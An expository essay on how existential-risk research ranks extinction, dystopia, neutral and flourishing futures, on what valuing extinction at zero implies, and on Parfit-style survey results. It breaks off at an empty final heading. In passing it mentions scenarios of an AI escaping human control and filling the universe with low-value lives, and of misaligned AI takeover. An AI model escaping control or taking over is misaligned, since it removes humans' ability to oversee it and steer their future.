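# Extinction, neutral worlds and dystopias: how existential-risk research ranks them, and what it means to value extinction at zero

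## The outcomes being ranked and the words used for them

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or permanently lose most of the value its future could have had. Researchers who study these risks have to compare futures such as a flourishing civilisation, a mediocre one, a planet with nobody on it, and a tyranny without end. Most agree that the flourishing civilisation is best. They agree much less about which future is worst, and in particular about whether a world full of suffering can be worse than extinction.

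How these outcomes are ranked affects which risks come first. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two programmes. One would lower the chance of extinction by a percentage point, and the other would lower by the same amount the chance of a permanent global tyranny in which most lives hold far more misery than happiness. If the tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction, the programmes do equal good. If it is much worse, preventing the tyranny does more good. The ranking also matters when preventing one outcome leads to the other. If a shelter saves a remnant of humanity from a pandemic but the survivors' descendants end up under the tyranny, the shelter is a benefit if extinction is worse and a harm if the tyranny is worse. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, allows that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise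 certainly have happened. The ranking also bears on whether the field should focus only on existential risk. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, that focus would make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but a future far worse than worthless is neither.

### Axiology, welfare and expected value

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It differs from a theory of what people ought to do. Someone can hold the axiological belief that an empty world would be better than a miserable one and also believe that nobody may kill people to bring the empty world about.

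Most of the axiologies in this debate start from lifetime welfare, which is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. If a woman's joys, friendships and achievements come to +30 in some unit, and her pain and grief come to -10, her lifetime welfare is +20. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is not, even if it contains many good days. A life at exactly zero is still somebody's life, so a world that contains such lives is not an empty world.

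The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of lifetime welfare across all beings with welfare who ever live (Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). Ten people at +20 and a hundred people at +2 both total 200, so neither outcome is better. Adding one person at -5 to either group lowers the total to 195, which makes the outcome worse. Bostrom works with a simplified theory of this kind. He assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether it has begun yet.

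Since nobody knows which future will come about, comparing policies also requires probabilities. The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A policy with a 90% chance of an outcome worth +100 and a 10% chance of one worth -200 has an expected value of 90 - 20 = 70.

If the future is large enough, even tiny reductions in existential risk have large expected value. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is then worth at least 100 million lives. This assumes, as he does, that lives usually have significant positive value. If the average future life had negative value, the same calculation would make preventing extinction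 an enormous expected loss.

### How the categories arose

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these outcomes into four classes:

- Bangs are relatively sudden extinctions, through a nuclear war, say, or an engineered virus.
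- In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a civilisation with powers far beyond present human ones. Exhausted resources could cause a crunch, and so could a world government that stops technological progress.
- In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a single human mind, copied onto a computer and then enhanced, has seized power.
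- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, for instance through evolutionary competition.

Bostrom concedes in that paper that humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as a disaster if it really were better not to exist. His definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He also writes that the enhanced mind's regime could, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". So the shrieks included futures of negative value as well as futures of small positive value from the beginning, and he had no separate name for the negative ones.

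In 2013 Bostrom rebuilt the scheme around technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Human extinction means humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or cycles endlessly between collapse and recovery. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the attainable value and cannot feasibly be put right. It may waste its technology from the outset, or flourish briefly and then decay. In subsequent ruination, later events, such as an encounter with hostile aliens, destroy a good start.

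Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, whereas identifying a flawed realization or a ruination requires a value judgement. He grants that some extinctions may be relatively benign on some theories. He nonetheless counts all four classes as existential catastrophes, and doesn't distinguish among them in his rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

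In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) reduced the classes to three, based on what gets locked in. They are extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

He divided dystopias further by how many of their inhabitants want them, and the EA Forum's topic page on the subject gives examples. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The page's example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a society in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but none can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's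 *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants support. They might have locked in a single fundamentalist religion or permanently failed to recognise some great injustice, and they may not notice that anything is wrong.

Writers mainly concerned with suffering introduced the category of s-risks after Bostrom's first scheme. An s-risk is a risk of suffering, whether by people, animals or digital minds, on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. This category partly overlaps with the older ones. A regime that enslaved billions of people for many generations could be an existential catastrophe and also cause suffering on this scale. Painless extinction is an existential catastrophe without the suffering. Suffering on this scale could also occur without an existential catastrophe. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest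 full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled.

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that whether a future counts as a catastrophe of suffering depends on the values of whoever applies the term. On a sufficiently negative-leaning ethic, a universe of happy people who occasionally feel a moment's melancholy for their ancestors would count. That example is extreme, but the definition of an s-risk does cover only the amount of suffering and leaves open how much happiness comes with it, so the definition alone doesn't determine where a future ranks.

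### Two senses of dystopia

In ordinary speech a dystopia is a place where people suffer. The EA Forum page instead defines it as a civilisation devoid of most value, compared with what could have been. The page notes that, on classical utilitarianism, a permanent world in which everybody lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest nations might count as a dystopia, because a world optimised for positive experience would contain so much more value. People in such a dystopia would still have lives well worth living, while those in Alexander's electric-shock society may well not. Ord's phrase fits both worlds, since "terrible" suggests misery and "little value" suggests a shortfall.

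The standard examples have the same ambiguity. Greaves, who favours defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value, lists several that involve no extinction. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a much smaller humanity might live permanently at subsistence level. A totalitarian regime might keep most future people in very low-welfare conditions. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support, which would mean fewer lives but not necessarily bad ones. In the subsistence and totalitarian cases, it matters a great deal whether welfare is slightly above zero or below it, and the descriptions fit either.

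Some writers would rather split the category. Arepo complains that a civilisation living happily on Earth until the sun dies, but never settling other worlds, counts as an existential catastrophe under current usage, and wants to separate the quality of future life from its quantity. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* uses a separate category for futures in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realises its potential. Its main example is a civilisation that carries on much as it has for the past few hundred years. Separating these futures from dystopias seems sensible, because lives in such a civilisation are worth living and lives in the electric-shock society are not. On the total view, a world containing only lives worth living ranks above an empty world, which ranks above a world containing only lives not worth living.

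### Two senses of a neutral world

"Neutral world" has no settled definition. The natural meaning is a lasting future with no net welfare, but two very different futures fit it.

One outcome is a world without sentient beings. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological intelligence. That world might be wealthy and capable, yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. According to the EA Forum page, people could drift into it by handing over more and more work to digital copies of themselves or to AI agents. Consciousness might then turn out to be impossible in computer hardware, or competition might favour agents without it. The machines might still claim to be conscious.

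The other is a world where good and bad lives cancel out, for example with 50 people at +10 and 50 at -10. On the total view it has the same value as the machine world. But some of its people have bad lives, so anyone who gives misery more weight than happiness will rank it lower.

Whether the unconscious world counts as extinction also depends on the definition used. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so the machines continue humanity and the outcome is a flawed realization. The best definition of extinction that Greaves finds is the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, and the machine world meets that definition. She adds that a takeover by non-sentient machines need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create many other beings with good lives.

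### Seven worlds to rank

Seven imaginary futures make these differences easier to work with. The table puts them in order on the total view.

| World | Future lives | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 at +20 | 2000 |
| Unequal | 90 at +10, 10 at -50 | 400 |
| Mediocre | 100 at +2 | 200 |
| Balanced | 50 at +10, 50 at -10 | 0 |
| Extinction | none | 0 |
| Machine world | none | 0 |
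| Dystopia | 100 at -10 | -1000 |

Dystopia, with a capital letter, is the world in which lives are not worth living. Mediocre is the world in which lives are worth living but fall far below what was possible. Many writers would also call Mediocre a dystopia.

On the total view, a world of suffering can be worse than no world. Dystopia ranks last, below the three worlds tied at zero. This result requires only adding negative numbers, with no special doctrine about suffering. Other results of the view are harder to accept. Unequal ranks above Mediocre, although ten people in Unequal have dreadful lives and nobody in Mediocre does. If those ten lives were at -90 instead of -50, Unequal would tie with Extinction. If they were any worse, Unequal would rank below Extinction, even though nine in ten of its people lived well.

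The foundation's first programme, which shifts one percentage point of probability from Extinction to Flourishing, adds 0.01 × 2000 = 20 to expected value, while the second, which shifts one point from Dystopia to Flourishing, adds 0.01 × 3000 = 30. If the foundation had valued Dystopia at zero, both programmes would have added 20.

These worlds are simpler than real futures in several ways. Each life is a single net figure, so a life at +2 could be decades of mild contentment or years of agony slightly outweighed by great joys, and many people would deny that the two are equally good. Extinction is immediate and painless and leaves nothing sentient behind, whereas a real extinction might well spare many animals, whose lives would also need figures. The table also counts only future lives. Including past lives would add the same amount to every row, so it would not change the order, but the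 Extinction row omits what people alive today would lose by dying early.

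## What it means to give extinction the value zero

In the table of seven worlds, the zero beside Extinction is the total value of all future lives, because there are none to add up. Much of the literature on existential risk also gives extinction the value zero, but as a convention, just as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at zero. Such a convention doesn't determine whether a world of suffering is worse than no world. But people often combine it with other claims about value, some of which are relevant to that question.

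### Moving the zero

Suppose someone replaces every value V with aV + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Because the probabilities of a policy's outcomes add up to one, a policy with expected value E now has expected value aE + b. Every policy's expected value changes by this same formula, so the policy that ranked best before still does.

For example, adding 1000 to the value of each of the seven worlds and then dividing by 3000 makes Dystopia worth 0, Extinction 0.33, Unequal 0.47 and Flourishing 1. Moving one percentage point of probability from Extinction to Flourishing added 20 to expected value before the rescaling and adds about 0.0067 after it. Moving a point from Dystopia to Flourishing added 30 before and adds 0.01 after, so it is one and a half times as good as the first change on both scales. But Flourishing was five times as valuable as Unequal, and now it is only about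 twice as valuable. Rescaling preserves the order of the worlds and the ratios between differences in value, but not the ratios between the values themselves or whether a value is positive or negative.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use this freedom explicitly. They consider moral views that can compare any two prospects, where a prospect is an outcome or a gamble over outcomes, and that satisfy the other standard axioms of expected utility theory:

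- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both A and B, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

Numbers can represent any view of this kind, and the numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Two stipulated values settle that choice. Extinction has the value 0, and a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has the value 1.

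Other futures can still have negative values when extinction is set at zero. In an illustration with three moral views, the worst feasible future has a value of -1 on two of them and -10,000 on the third. So a writer can value extinction at zero and still think some dystopias are thousands of times as bad as the best future is good.

Some views don't fit on this scale. Someone might think that no chance of Flourishing, however high, could make up for even the smallest chance of Dystopia. This view violates continuity, because no gamble between Flourishing and Dystopia would be exactly as good as Extinction. Someone else might think that an empty world can't be compared with a populated one. Both people may have firm opinions about extinction, but assigning it any number, including zero, would misrepresent their views.

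### The zero point of a life

Adding the same constant to the value of every outcome doesn't change their ranking, but adding a constant to the welfare of every life can, because outcomes contain different numbers of lives. If we subtract 3 from each life in the table, Mediocre becomes a hundred lives at -1, with a total of -100. Extinction has no lives, so it stays at 0 and now ranks above Mediocre instead of below it. So anyone who compares a populated world with an empty one needs a view about which lives are worth living, and perhaps also about critical levels, the welfare a life must exceed before adding it improves an outcome.

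Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, lists "the zero point of value" among the considerations that could make humanity's expansion into space look better or worse. He imagines an artificial intelligence that escapes human control and fills the universe with beings whose lives contain a little value, in the form of muzak and potatoes, and a little disvalue, such as boredom. Whether this future is better than nothing depends on exactly where zero is set. Because there would be so many of these beings, a slight disagreement about the value of one such life becomes an enormous disagreement about the total.

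This sensitivity matters for his own conclusions. He scored the arguments for and against human expansion and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. He urges heavy scepticism about all such estimates. The weak results look especially fragile because a modest change in the zero point could reverse their sign.

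Anthis also thinks that value has no natural unit, and he chooses to treat one unit of happiness and one unit of suffering as equal. A different choice would change the value of some lives from positive to negative or the reverse. For example, a life with +15 of happiness and -10 of suffering is worth +5 if the two count equally, but -5 if suffering counts double.

Economic models of extinction rely on the same kind of judgement. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, study how the risk of extinction affects people's patience. In their model of social welfare, the population grows or shrinks at a steady rate until an extinction date T and is zero afterwards. Welfare is the sum of people's utility from consumption up to T. If the chance of extinction in each period is M, the chance that humanity survives the first T periods and dies out in the next is (1 - M)^T × M. Expected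 welfare is the average of the sums for all possible extinction dates, weighted by the probability of each date.

With a constant population, each period in the distant future then has 1 - M times the weight of the period before. At M = 1%, a delay of a hundred periods reduces the weight to about 37% of what it was. A higher perceived risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay for long-term projects, including projects to prevent extinction. This is the paradox in the paper's title. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular project would lower the risk.

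The periods after T contribute nothing because nobody is alive in them, so the ranking of histories can depend on where the utility function sets zero. Compare a civilisation that lasts 100 years at a utility of 5 a year with one that lasts 200 years at 3. The totals are 500 and 600, so the longer history is better. If we subtract 2 from every year before extinction, the totals become 300 and 200, and the shorter history is better. The formula also allows negative utilities, so if every period of life were worse than nothing, a higher risk of extinction would raise expected welfare.

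In another paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the same two economists imagine a benevolent planner who can develop transformative AI, which would speed up economic growth but lead to certain extinction at a known date. They ask how late that date must be for the planner to accept. Under one set of assumptions, including a coefficient of risk aversion of 1.5, it is about 196 years after the AI takes over. The planner requires a later date if the population is more patient or more averse to risk, and accepts an earlier one if AI brings faster growth. The date also depends on how much better a year of life is assumed to be than no life. Adding a constant to the utility of every year would favour the longer history and make the required date later.

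*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models whether scientific progress is worth its dangers. In the model, a "civilization-killing event" reduces all future utility to zero. According to a note, the value needn't be exactly zero, as long as it is very small relative to the alternatives. Zero is a reasonable approximation if the event leaves nobody behind, or a few survivors with tolerable lives. It would be a poor approximation for a lasting dystopia, just as valuing Dystopia at zero would make the foundation's second programme look no better than its first.

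Health economists use a similar convention for individuals. They measure the benefits of treatment in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. To value an illness, an interviewer may ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness, and someone who answers seven gives it a value of 0.7. Zero is a reference point and not the bottom of the scale, because people judge some conditions, such as unrelenting extreme pain, to be worse than being dead, and these get negative values. The analogy with extinction is limited, since a patient's death ends a life that had already begun, whereas extinction also prevents future lives.

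### Claims that don't follow from the zero

The convention of valuing extinction at zero doesn't imply that extinction is exactly as good as a populated world whose good and bad lives cancel out, although the total view does. A person who counts suffering double could value Extinction at 0 and Balanced at 500 - 1000 = -500.

Even on the total view, few populated worlds would have a value of exactly zero. Anthis says the number of future lives wouldn't matter if their average value were exactly zero, but he adds that this might seem less likely than there being exactly zero people. In a large population, a small average departure from zero produces a large total. If 10^16 people live at an average of +0.01, the total is 10^14, and at an average of -0.01 it is -10^14. Someone might call both worlds roughly neutral because life in them is barely better or worse than nothing, but the first is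 far better than extinction and the second is far worse.

Another claim is that no future is worse than zero. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes the prevailing approach to improving the future as avoiding "roughly zero-value futures", such as human extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI. This may be a claim about likelihood, that terrible futures are possible but most realistic failures would be worth about nothing. That reading is close to the all-or-nothing picture of likely futures that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. It may instead be a claim about value, that nothing could be worse than extinction.

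The claim about value is much harder to defend. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that any meaningful lower limit on value is implausible, because however bad a dystopia is, one could apparently make it twice as bad by enlarging it or intensifying the suffering. A lower limit at zero also leads to reckless choices. If Dystopia counts as zero, a gamble with a 1% chance of Flourishing and a 99% chance of Dystopia is worth +20 and beats certain extinction. If Dystopia counts as -1000, the same gamble is worth 20 - 990 = -970.

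Giving extinction the value zero does not show that all extinctions are equally bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population goes to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay posted online in August 2025, OscarD objected that this definition covers very different outcomes. He argued that the value should be negative if everyone dies violently and in pain, but positive if the population declines to zero over a million years while people live pleasantly. He assumed they meant something like everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow. MacAskill accepted the objection, replying that they should at least have said "near-term extinction" and that an outcome worth exactly zero would need a very specific description.

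The objection matters because every possible future ends in extinction. As Greaves points out, the heat death of the universe will eventually make life impossible, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Giving extinction the value zero therefore requires specifying when it happens. The main essay refers to near-term extinction when introducing its measure of value, while the summary refers to extinction "in a few hundred years". If eight billion people at a time live for eighty years each, three centuries contain about 30 billion lives. That number is negligible compared with the 10^16 lives that Bostrom thinks a habitable Earth could hold, but not to someone who cares mostly about the next few generations.

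### Percentages and ceilings

It is common to describe a future as achieving some percentage of the best one. These percentages depend on the zero.

| World | Percentage of Flourishing, with Extinction at zero | Percentage of Flourishing, with Dystopia at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100% | 100% |
| Unequal | 20% | 47% |
| Mediocre | 10% | 40% |
| Extinction | 0% | 33% |
| Dystopia | -50% | 0% |

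The percentages in the two columns differ because they describe different gambles. Unequal is exactly as good as a 20% chance of Flourishing with Extinction otherwise, or a 47% chance of Flourishing with Dystopia otherwise. The second gamble needs a higher chance of Flourishing because Dystopia is worse than Extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also use gambles to define value. They count a eutopia as more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the eutopia and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future.

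When a percentage is turned into a category, it is easy to forget that the percentage was measured from extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future, and a eutopia if it achieves at least 90%. If Flourishing is the best feasible future, a world with a total welfare of 600 achieves 30% when measured from Extinction, so it is not mostly-great, but it would be if measured from Dystopia, because it would then achieve 53%. Whether humanity will probably miss most of the value it could have had can therefore depend on which outcome is set at zero.

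A world with a low percentage isn't necessarily miserable, and neither is a dystopia in the broad sense. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes our own world with all the harm and pain removed, which might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. In the running example, if we multiplied the population of Flourishing by a million, Mediocre would fall from 10% of the best outcome to 0.00001%, even though nothing in it had changed.

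The position of the zero can change which option is best if the value of a world has an upper limit. People who doubt that a world with twice as many happy people is always twice as good may prefer this bounded view, on which extra welfare adds less and less value. Suppose a world with total welfare x has the value x / (x + 500), which approaches 1 as x grows. With Extinction at zero, Flourishing is worth 0.80 and Unequal 0.44. A guarantee of Unequal is then better than a 50–50 gamble between Flourishing and Extinction, which is worth 0.40.

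If we instead measure welfare from Dystopia, by adding 1000 to each total before applying the formula, Flourishing is worth 0.86, Unequal 0.74 and Extinction 0.67. The same gamble is worth 0.76 and now beats Unequal, even though the worlds and the formula are unchanged. Adding a constant after applying the formula would not affect the ranking, but adding it to the welfare totals first can, because the zero determines where extra welfare starts to count for less. Someone with a bounded view therefore has to justify their choice of zero.

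Anyone who puts a ceiling on value also has to decide whether to subtract bad things from good ones before or after applying it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare an outcome with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to an outcome with 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose x units of good add x / (x + 2) to an outcome's value, and x units of bad reduce it by the same amount. If we subtract first, the mixed outcome has 9 units of good left and is worth 0.82, more than the 0.71 for the purely good one. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately, the mixed outcome is worth 0.83 - 0.33 = 0.50, less than the purely good one.

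Each method has an odd result near zero. A universe with a million galaxies full of good things and a million full of equally weighty bad things has the same value as extinction if the bad is subtracted from the good beforehand. If a single star system with a hundred billion happy and free people is then added, and such a society counts as nearly ideal by itself, the whole universe becomes nearly ideal, even though the million galaxies of bad things remain. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. Treating good and bad separately avoids the problem but makes the view extremely demanding. According to their summary, on a natural model a civilisation could miss the mostly-great threshold if as little as one part in 10^22 of its resources went to bad things.

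In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, OscarD suggested a compromise. He would multiply average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out as the population grows, but keep the function linear for worlds below zero. Adding one happy star system to two million galaxies would then barely change anything. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view. He had other objections, including that near-term extinction would probably come out as very good in expectation. Happy worlds would run into a ceiling on this view while miserable worlds had no floor. The illustration with the worst future at -10,000 shows how strong the effect can be. If the only other possibility is the best feasible future, at +1, a chance of the worst future of about one in 10,000 is enough to make extinction equally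 good. (Comparing the zeros of different moral theories brings further problems, since each theory could give extinction a zero and still disagree about how much is at stake.)

### Existential catastrophe as lost expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin with the example of a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If an existential catastrophe is simply extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe. They think most of the damage came earlier, when the regime took over.

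Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe as the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential handles this case. It has trouble with a regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that such a takeover is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent it. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The takeover then counts even if some hope remains, and if that hope later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. They let "value" mean whatever we care about, and don't say what has a value of zero.

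Greaves supplies a reference point. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Since this is a difference between two values, it needs no privileged zero. Her definition says that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) - E(V given C) > α × [E(V) - E(V given X)],

where X is immediate, painless extinction and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. The left side is the expected value lost through C, and the bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future. Adding a constant to V changes neither side, and multiplying V by a positive number changes both in proportion.

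"Given C" can mean "on learning that C has happened" or "if C were to happen". Suppose a dictatorship has secretly become permanent, and the public, which still hopes to overthrow it, finds this out. The discovery is strong evidence that the future will be terrible, so on the first reading the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery only revealed it. She therefore prefers the second reading, which excludes reasoning backwards from C to what might have caused it. On this reading the discovery isn't a catastrophe, because it doesn't make the dictatorship permanent. She also considers a definition based on changes in objective chances over time, but is inclined against it because it is unclear which level of description of the world, from chemistry up to social science, should determine those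 chances.

Her reference point removes the arbitrary zero, but the definition still depends on how bad extinction is. Suppose there is a 34% chance of Flourishing, at +2000, and a 66% chance of Dystopia, at -1000. The expected value is 680 - 660 = +20. If an event shifts one percentage point of probability from Flourishing to Dystopia, the expected value falls to 660 - 670 = -10. This loss of 30 is 150% of the original expected value, so the event is an existential catastrophe on both definitions.

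If the chance of Flourishing had been 90%, the expected value would have been 1700, and losing one percentage point would have reduced it by the same 30, or less than 2%. The fraction is large in the first case only because good and bad possibilities nearly cancel out, which makes the total small. Gains can look large for the same reason. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Raising the chance of Flourishing from 34% to 35% would seem to qualify, because it takes expected value from 20 to 50.

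If we measure from Dystopia instead, the 34% chance is worth 1020, and losing a percentage point reduces that value by about 3%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition could therefore give either answer, depending on where we put the zero. Greaves's definition avoids this ambiguity by always measuring from extinction, but it gives stranger results once expected value falls below that of extinction. At a 33% chance of Flourishing, the bracket in her formula is -10. With α at 90%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than -9. An event that changes nothing qualifies because its loss is 0. An event that raises the chance of Flourishing to 33.2% makes things better, but it also qualifies because its loss is -6. Extinction doesn't qualify because its loss is -10.

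Greaves doesn't intend the definition for such cases. She assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that the definition picks out very bad events only if this is true. She grants that the assumption is controversial. Some theories of population ethics may not support it, and views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to. Some people also think that humanity harms other species so much that its early extinction would be an improvement. Many of these people would still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, so they need some other benchmark.

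She leaves open what the benchmark should be, because it probably depends on why extinction isn't very bad. If the reason is the harm that humans do to animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the intrinsic value of human lives. For the gamble between Flourishing and Dystopia, a natural alternative is to compare losses with the fixed gap of 2000 between Flourishing and Extinction. Each percentage point lost from the chance of Flourishing would then equal 1.5% of the benchmark, whatever the starting odds. This makes the definition more stable, but it requires agreement on how good the best future would be, and people who see little value in creating happy lives won't accept a gap of 2000.

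## The view that extinction and dystopia can be counted together as failure

People who think a flourishing future would be vastly better than extinction have a reason to sort futures into just two groups, success and failure. If success is worth far more than any other outcome, it hardly matters whether failure means an empty planet, a stagnant civilisation or a mild tyranny. The sensible aim is then to make success as likely as possible.

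### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He ranked peace best and the war that kills everyone worst. He expected most people to say that the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger.

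With eight billion people alive, the war that leaves survivors kills 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit was also counting what the survivors' descendants could do. If we shrink the billion years for which Earth should stay habitable to a day, ten thousand years of civilisation take up less than a second. Parfit (2017) again judged in a later article that a future without people would probably be very much worse, given what people could achieve on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

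The argument assumes that the survivors recover and that their descendants live well. If the survivors never rebuilt, the smaller war would only postpone extinction. If their descendants ended up in a long-lasting Dystopia, the smaller war would be worse than the larger one on the total view.

### How people answer Parfit's question

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They replaced the nuclear wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and the 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. In their main study, 1,251 British participants each read one of five versions of the three outcomes and ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the total catastrophe worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the partial catastrophe or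 the one between the partial and the total catastrophe. The researchers counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The control version only described the three outcomes. A second version replaced people with zebras, and a third had the catastrophe sterilize people instead of killing them. A fourth reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. The utopia version added that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression.

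Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
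|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed correctly that most people would not find extinction uniquely bad, but most did when told that the future would be very good. In the British sample, 50 of 213 people found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, compared with 165 of 215 in the utopia version. The reminder about the long term accounts for only part of this increase, so the quality of the future seems to matter as well as its length. The zebra and sterilisation results suggest that people otherwise focus on the immediate deaths, although the effect of sterilisation in the US sample was not statistically significant.

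A smaller survey in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Among 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

The utopia version is also the only one that says extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have cared about that loss and not only about lost happiness. Participants said which difference was greater but not by how much, and the case for concentrating on extinction depends on the second difference being enormous. Since no version included a dystopia, the experiments don't show whether people would count a lasting tyranny together with extinction or consider it much worse. They support Parfit's claim that losing a very good future makes extinction especially bad, but that is only half of the case for sorting futures into success and failure.

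Few people give extinction anything like the priority that Parfit's reasoning suggests. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample. Between 66% and 70% of respondents said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. When 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, below improving law and order and above improving transport.

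### From enormous stakes to two categories

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) extends Parfit's reasoning to the settlement of space. Other stars could support so many people that a huge number of possible lives are lost with every year of delay in reaching them. Bostrom argues that safety still matters far more than faster technological progress. If the stars remain usable for a billion years and civilisation would produce value at a steady rate, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of the total. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains about as much, and no realistic policy would delay settlement for nearly that long. Bostrom concludes that for a utilitarian who holds the total view and is neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

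Maxipok treats every existential catastrophe alike, which does little harm if the differences in value among failures are tiny compared with the gap between failure and success. Suppose success is worth 1,000,000, every failure is worth between -100 and +100, and the chance of failure is 20%. Moving one percentage point of probability from failure to success adds about 10,000 to expected value. Changing every failure from the worst kind to the best adds at most 0.2 × 200 = 40. Someone could think a world worth -100 would be terrible to live in and still ignore the differences among failures when setting priorities.

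The seven worlds don't fit this pattern, because Dystopia is half as far below zero as Flourishing is above it. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes an existential catastrophe as an event that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. That description fits the example with failures near zero but excludes Dystopia, which most definitions include.

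### Dichotomy

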